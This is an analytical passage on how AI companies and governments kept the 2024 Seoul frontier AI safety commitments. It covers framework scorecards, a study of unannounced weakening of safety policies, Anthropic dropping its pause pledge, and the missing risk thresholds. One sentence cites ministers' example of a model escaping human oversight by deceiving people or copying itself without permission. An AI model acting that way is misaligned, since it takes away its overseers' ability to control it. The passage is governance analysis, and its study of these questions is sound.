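The excuse about lagging behind is weakest for Mistral and Z.ai. The US government's testing center found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point (CAISI (2026)). Companies are meant to set thresholds before their models reach them, and they can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. The excuse is therefore weak even if GLM-5.2 falls outside the definition of frontier AI, as Z.ai could argue because open-weight models still trail the best closed ones.

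Mistral launched its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a preview in October 2026 and boasted of its hacking skills. The model scored 82% on a test that involves reproducing a real software vulnerability and then fixing it, the highest of any model, partly because several leading closed models refuse the task. Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions to red-team. The Seoul signatories had this kind of testing in mind, but Mistral has not publicly said what findings would have led it to withhold the weights.

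### What the twelve frameworks contain

The promise covered the frameworks' content as well as their publication date. The December 2025 edition of METR's survey records which elements appear in each framework, and three of those elements correspond closely to clauses II and IV. Of the twelve frameworks, nine include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

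Only six of the twenty signatories have all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality.

Some of the frameworks' wording is very loose. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to protect dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable", which is roughly what a company would do without a framework. Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text has no such condition. There is a real argument for it, since one careful company can't prevent a danger that its competitors create anyway, but if every company waits for the others, none of them is committed to acting.

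The most detailed assessment of the documents is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work, or worked, at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from an earlier proposal, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

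Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework that didn't mention a subject scored 0%, a partial treatment with few details scored 25%, and a thorough one with minor gaps scored 75%. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for every score, so a company can see which sentences lowered its score.

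| Company | Thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
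| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The median company scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best competitor on every criterion. About half of what they were looking for therefore already exists somewhere in the industry, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. Most companies named no senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

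Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. The signatories had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company had crossed a threshold, but for many of these frameworks it isn't possible. The companies couldn't adopt thresholds from governments either, because ministers had planned to propose some before the Paris summit but produced none.

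The 18% score does not measure how much of the Seoul promise the median company kept, though. The companies never promised to manage risk like a nuclear operator, and none of the eight clauses mentions a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. They also scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company would score well for a thorough document even if it ignored its own rules, and badly for a thin one even if its practices were careful. A framework earns points for including a threshold even if the threshold is set far too high.

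The rankings also depend on these choices. Meta scored just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because its framework described more explicitly how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which also counted research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, and the published reasoning makes favouritism easier to spot, but the overlap is still awkward. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any company's exact place, because the six companies with all three of METR's elements are also the top six in the table, with Amazon tied for sixth.

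### Why the White House scores were so much higher

The scores Wang and colleagues gave companies for their 2023 White House commitments look far better, ranging from 13% to 83%. OpenAI scored highest on those commitments, at 83%, but only 33% for its Seoul framework.

Most of the difference comes from the criteria. Wang and colleagues gave credit wherever a company's own blog posts, research papers or technical reports showed that it had done what it promised, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked only at the framework itself. One of Wang and colleagues' indicators is whether the company advances AI safety research, which any large developer can satisfy with a few papers. Companies do much better when judged on whether they have done something than on whether they have committed in detail to what they will do next.

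The same companies do score well in both studies. The six highest scorers on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, and all six are at or above the median in the Seoul study. They are the richest developers and have the largest safety and policy teams, so the scores may partly reflect which companies have the resources to write things down.

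Wang and colleagues also concluded that a single set of promises suits some signatories badly, because companies play different roles. They suggested tailoring commitments to individual companies or to layers of the supply chain. If the governments had done this in Seoul, they might have asked Samsung for something it could sensibly deliver and kept the framework promise for companies building frontier models. Fewer companies would then have made that promise, and failing to publish a framework would have been harder to excuse.

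### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The first big public argument over whether a signatory was keeping its Seoul promise concerned Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google released the model, then its most capable, without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google described the release as experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller account of its safety tests at the end of April.

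That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, coordinated by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after release.

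Google can reasonably defend the delay. The companies agreed in Seoul to assess models before deploying them and to report publicly on their capabilities and limitations, but they didn't agree to publish the report by launch day. Google could have finished the testing in time and written it up slowly. The delay is harder to defend under the spirit of the promise. Calling the model experimental didn't change its capabilities, and millions of people could use it before anyone outside the company could read about the tests.

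The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Under Clause VIII, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google's card mentioned external testers without naming them, and the company clarified the British institute's role only when a journalist asked, five months after the release. The phrase "if at all" allows a company to say that no government was involved, but not to leave the matter unclear.

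xAI did worse than Google. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Their scores can't capture this kind of failure, because companies earn points for written promises whether or not they keep them.

### Who kept count

The governments that announced the commitments did not publish a tally of which companies had kept them. On the day of the announcement, a journalist asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), the department answered, "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves."

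Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog group, announced the first results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F, probably the same six that METR lists as missing. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. Meta and xAI had published documents but were still among the ten, because the group judged the documents' contents as well as their dates.

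None of these groups is neutral. METR came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, and its head, Beth Barnes, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute campaign for stricter control of AI. But anyone can check a publication date, and the groups agree on which companies published. They disagree mainly about how good the documents are, which is a matter of judgement.

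Outsiders can't see how companies apply the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its 2026 index, which lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress, two years after Seoul. These ratings rely heavily on the companies' own disclosures, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't return the survey. Without an independent audit, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has strict internal rules or none, or whether no model has reached a threshold or the company has quietly ignored it.

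Governments may know more than the public about the companies' safety plans, because Clause VII allows companies to share sensitive details with their home governments. Nobody outside knows how many have. Bengio and colleagues report that Mistral and IBM have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework. Mistral may therefore have written the framework it promised in Seoul and sent it to the AI Office. The regulator could then judge it, but this would not fulfil Mistral's promise to publish it.

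## How the published frameworks changed after Seoul

The companies in Seoul left themselves room to rewrite their frameworks. In AGORA's copy of the text, they said their approaches under all eight clauses "may evolve", and they promised to explain any change in public updates. Read literally, the text lets a company drop even Clause IV, the promise to withhold a model if the company can't bring its risks below the thresholds, as long as it publicly explains why. That makes the duty to explain important, and outsiders can check whether companies have met it.

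### The silent revision study

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often the companies tell readers what they have changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve published frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a "redline" (a copy with every edit marked). Seven companies had issued at least two versions, while Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had issued only one.

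Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in four steps:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version, meaning any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may".
2. Find each commitment in the later version and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Then list the new commitments. This produced 710 commitments across the twelve pairs.
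3. Decide whether each change is material. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold or trigger for action, who acts, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.
4. For each material change, read only the company's own explanation and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

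If the answer to the last question is yes, the change counts as announced. If the company mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it had changed, the change counts as partly announced. If the company didn't mention the commitment even in general terms, the change counts as silent.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that a reader of the explanation would miss. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as missed, and the lenient rate counts only changes that were not announced at all.

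Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes. Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It announced 28 of the changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 58/86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27/86, or 0.31.

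Anthropic explained some of its changes at length, including its decision to drop its promise to pause training under certain conditions. It announced others only in part. Version 2.2 of its framework required a full safety assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for efficiency gains). Anthropic announced a new schedule of reports every three to six months, but not that it had removed this trigger. It made other changes without announcing them, such as dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document.

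Anthropic's explanation had the same problem, even though it was the longest in the study at more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to recording the differences between versions in a changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to the announcement.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
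|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
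| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions, readers who relied on the companies' explanations would miss 64% of material changes on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which gave no explanations. It revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu counted 88 material changes and found no explanation for any of them. Counting all 88 as missed would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so this is the clearest failure to keep the promise to explain changes.

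### What the companies loosened

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. These figures include xAI but exclude the 173 commitments that companies added, about 60% of which came from Meta and Anthropic. Counting additions, the companies strengthened or added 249 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230, so the frameworks haven't simply shrunk. Some of the additions may be quite weak, though, because a sentence saying that a company "may" do something counts as a commitment.

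On the strict measure, readers would miss 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient measure, they would miss 33% and 30%, respectively. Companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings less clearly.

Some important promises changed with little notice. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to continue to enable outside research and government access for model releases. Version 2, from April 2025, keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference. OpenAI still has a testing agreement with the US government, so the new wording may not have changed much in practice. But the governments at Bletchley wanted this kind of access, and OpenAI no longer promises it in its framework.

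Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds much harder to test in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, although it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The threshold had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number.

By late March 2025, Meta had revised the framework it published that February but kept the same version number. The new text covered models that exceed frontier capabilities but no longer those that match them, although the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes both.

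### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that one person, Zhu, designed the rules, expected a particular result and settled the disputed cases, with AI models doing much of the coding. No other human coded the changes independently. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one. Zhu then had the same model repeat the work three times, re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed, and had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty.

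The coders mostly agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether a company had announced it. On that question, the two other models' agreement with Zhu, corrected for chance, was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. The disputes were mostly about whether a change counted as "announced" or "partly announced".

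The lenient rate is less robust than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on what counts as a single change. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

All the AI coders were also Anthropic products, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 material changes. The results don't seem especially favorable to Anthropic, but repeating the coding with another company's model would have been an easy check. Zhu has published the documents, codes and supporting quotations, so someone else can still run that check.

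A rate also doesn't measure how much a change matters, because dropping a promise to pause and lengthening the interval between internal meetings each count as one change. Leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't prove that the company meant to hide it, since the people who write the changelog may describe only the parts they worked on. The individual cases, which anyone can read in the original documents, are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages.

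### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements. It first softened this promise in October 2024, when version 2.0 allowed the chief executive and another senior official to approve interim measures instead, provided these gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's explanation. Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training some models until stronger security was in place.

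Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the general promise, and this time Anthropic said so openly. The company divided its policy into plans it would carry out whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued mainly that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

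Anthropic (2026) added three more reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety. Third, some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights, which aims to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

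Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund summarise his argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The vagueness of the thresholds is a good reason for Anthropic to change how it measures risk, but a poor reason to drop the pause. The company wrote that in unclear cases it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The argument about competitors does support dropping the pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

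Many people took this as a broken promise. In a comment on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that some outsiders now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were less worried. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they pointed out that the company wasn't lowering any existing safeguard.

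Anthropic explained the change and gave its reasons, so it kept that part of its Seoul promise for the pause itself. However, it no longer accepts Clause IV without conditions. METR's December 2025 survey credited Anthropic with conditions for halting both development and deployment, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 34%, but both assessed a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

Strikingly, neither Anthropic's new policy nor its announcement mentions Seoul. Sixteen companies had accepted Clause IV on the same day. If Anthropic had expected the others to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear pausing alone.

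### What replaced the promise

Anthropic offered two new commitments in exchange. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals the company describes as ambitious but not binding. The other is a Risk Report every three to six months that must set out the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead.

So far there is some evidence of follow-through. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal due in January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders paid to look for flaws. Anthropic set that goal and judged its own success, and Williams and Freund object that the company is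 largely assessing its own work.

Anthropic's later revisions have been easier to follow because it has published a redline for each version from 3.1 to 3.4. Zhu checked the first of these and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written explanations omitted or only partly described two of them. A redline takes almost no work to produce, so it's hard to see why Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

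On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the industry to slow down instead, and says the company hopes to formalise its recent voluntary steps over time.

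The pause makes the lost promise look somewhat less important, because Anthropic held back models without being required to. But the pause covers general release, not training, and the company's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as the latest. Outsiders can't look up what has to happen before the pause ends, which a good threshold would have made clear.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

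Other companies' safeguards, like Anthropic's, depend on their competitors. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added a provision, listed in the changelog, that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said its release decisions could take into account *marginal risk*, the extra danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu found no such provision in the previous version.

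The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although the company promised to press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do better or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong safeguards and lowered them if rivals fell short.

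In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures. Neither covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is an improvement, but "consider" ranks near the bottom of Zhu's scale of obligation.

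The argument for such clauses, like the one for Google's condition on its own protocols, is that one careful company can't prevent a danger its competitors create anyway.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose company A relaxes a safeguard because company B lacks it, and company C then relaxes its own because A and B both lack it. A and C can each truthfully say that they added little to the existing risk, yet the total risk has grown. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards in this way. Each company also judges its rivals' safeguards itself, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

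The companies could limit the damage by matching their rivals' improvements as well as their failures. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay a release until it has. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise.

### Revision as learning

Not every weakened commitment is a betrayal. Companies wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience using them, and some of the original rules were probably bad. Anthropic once required a full round of testing every three months. It found that this pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The change counts as a weakening under Zhu's rules, but it may well have made the testing more useful.

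Williams and Freund make a broader version of this argument. Once Anthropic no longer expected to keep its promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came. The second choice would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly. A framework that never changes isn't obviously a better sign, and the five companies that have published only one version may have stopped thinking about theirs.

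This is a good defence of open revision but not of silent revision. A company that has learned something can say what it learned, as Anthropic did about its testing schedule. Google DeepMind may have had a sound reason to remove the figure from its threshold, but it told readers that the definitions had become sharper. Replacing a measurable threshold with a vague one also makes it harder to learn whether the original was set in the right place.

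The argument about competitors is also different, because a company that stops trusting its rivals to behave well has learned something about them, but nothing new about how dangerous its own models are.

### The laws that now require frameworks

Since 2025, some governments have begun to require by law what the companies promised in Seoul. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their framework to the European Commission's AI Office, review it at least once a year, and send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

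California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. They must publish any "material modification" within thirty days, along with a justification. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and have no equivalent in the Seoul commitments.

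The Seoul pledge probably contributed to these laws, because legislators had existing documents to build on. California's law now matters more than the pledge in requiring large developers to have a published framework, because the state can fine a company that doesn't comply, while a company that ignored the Seoul deadline got a bad grade from a watchdog group.

The law has less effect on what a framework contains. In California the company writes the rules that the state holds it to, so a developer worried about fines has a reason to promise less. Microsoft is a small example of law weakening a pledge. It used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, to align with "regulatory obligations".

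Some companies also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. If regulators look only at the compliance document, the better-known voluntary policy stays as unenforceable as it was in 2024. Changes to the compliance documents can also be hard to verify. Anthropic's has an itemised changelog, but Zhu couldn't find the three earlier versions on the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

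The new duties have not made revisions easier to follow so far. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but they give no sign that it helped. Zhu blames the form of the duty, which lets a company justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that regulators require a list of every material change and its direction.

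The harder test is whether California will enforce the duty already in its law. xAI published a new version of its framework on 30 June 2026. Zhu found 44 material changes in it, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated provisions, and no published justification for them. That doesn't establish a violation, because the statute doesn't define a material modification. But by not justifying the changes, xAI broke the promise it made in Seoul, and a regulator now has grounds to ask about it.

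## Paris, 2025: the missing risk thresholds and the new funds and coalitions

Governments, like the companies, had work due by the Paris summit. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready before leaders met in Paris the following February. They missed that date, and the leaders in Paris made different promises, about public-interest AI, the environment and large investments.

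### What the ministers planned

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit promised to work with companies, academics and civil society groups to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could make a model that dangerous. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups to get chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

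The governments' thresholds differ from the ones the companies promised. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set "thresholds where risks become severe". A model past the governments' threshold would need safeguards, but its developer could still release it. A shared threshold would still have been useful, because each company in Seoul decided for itself what counted as an intolerable risk, and a common definition of "severe" would have made it easier to spot a company that had set its own threshold far too high.

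The ministers called this an "ambition", but officials later described it in firmer terms. The British government said in its press release that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". A few months later, the OECD wrote in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds". It is fairest to judge the countries by the ministers' own, looser wording, which one joint draft before 10 February 2025 would have met.

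### Nine months of consultation

The OECD did most of the visible work. It opened the public consultation after the Seoul summit and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October 2024. It asked fairly basic questions about how far thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be valuable, and what requirements a system should face once it exceeded one.

On 14 November, less than three months before Paris, an OECD expert group heard early results from the consultation, with 45 participants, and from a survey of 166 experts. According to the OECD's summary of the meeting (2025), respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes call for different thresholds. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce, but they disagreed about what should happen when a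 model crossed one. Some people at the meeting wondered when thresholds were the right tool. They suggested that a threshold, like a speed limit, makes sense where danger rises sharply beyond a certain point, which may not always be the case.

This research was useful, but it gave ministers no proposal to accept or reject. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, urged governments to take four steps at the Paris summit. The first was to agree that the world needed shared thresholds, a position ministers had already roughly taken in May.

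The OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute ran a two-hour session on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, at an engineering campus in the Paris suburb of Palaiseau. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the British institute and the nuclear and aviation fields, but no ministers.

Even a breakthrough at the Palaiseau session would probably have come too late to add a threshold to the Paris statement without reopening a finished text. The EU's member states had approved the statement at 7:09 the previous evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The newsletter Transformer, which had leaked the draft, found the final version identical to it.

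### Why nobody wrote a threshold

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the session, describes why thresholds are difficult to set. American aviation regulators require that a failure bad enough to prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They can set that figure because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Frontier models are new, keep changing and have countless uses, so nobody can estimate a comparable probability with much confidence. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

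Governments could have started with *capability thresholds*, which are easier to set than probabilities because they depend on what a model can do, and both developers and governments can test that. Participants noted that companies often set such thresholds in the same three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. The ministers in Seoul had already named versions of the first and the third. Governments could probably have produced a rough proposal, such as a list of safeguards for any model that gives a beginner substantial help towards making a biological weapon.

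The politics of setting thresholds may have been harder than the science. The participants acknowledged that deciding how safe is safe enough involves value judgements. Testers can find out what a model can do, but only the ministers had the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, and there is little sign that they tried. The session ended with open questions, including what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold, and an email address for researchers working on them. The full report on the expert survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), is dated August, half a year after the summit.

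The ministers never promised to publish their proposals, so officials may have exchanged drafts in private. Any such drafts had no visible effect on what the leaders signed.

### What the leaders wrote about Seoul

In the copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, "note" is about the weakest verb, since it acknowledges something without supporting it. The leaders then turn to information integrity and transparency without mentioning risk thresholds or asking which companies had published their frameworks, although the deadline for publishing them was that week.

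The leaders listed other events for following up on "our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, China's World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. None of these events had any responsibility for what governments and companies had promised in Seoul. Nobody withdrew the pledge on risk thresholds, so it formally still stands.

### Whether governments have agreed one since

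Some individual governments have thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used a figure of 10^26. Twenty-seven countries back the EU's figure, but it measures computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. It also did not come from the Seoul pledge, because the OECD was already citing both figures in its 2024 consultation. Trump's order of June 2026 defines "covered" models by what they can do, which is closer to what the ministers had in mind, but only one government sets that threshold.

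International meetings in 2026 didn't set the missing risk thresholds either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the G7 summit in France, the first UN dialogue on AI with all 193 member states, and several other meetings, and describes no agreed threshold among their outcomes. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and their most detailed AI promises concerned children's safety online. A new UN scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, deliberately made no policy recommendations.

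In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI, including mandatory testing before release. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would, among other things, bring states together when AI capabilities cross "agreed-upon thresholds" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). These governments were still asking for thresholds more than two years after Seoul. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore signed both the Seoul pledge and this call. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and India signed the Seoul pledge but not the new call. China did not sign the new call either.

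France tried again in November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron launched a Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they aim to lay the foundations "for safe adoption". A risk threshold would help people decide when to shut a model down, but there is still little sign that governments have agreed on one.

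### Who signed in Paris and who refused

More countries signed the Paris statement than either of the two government texts from Seoul. China signed it after signing neither Seoul text, but the US and the UK, which had signed both, refused.

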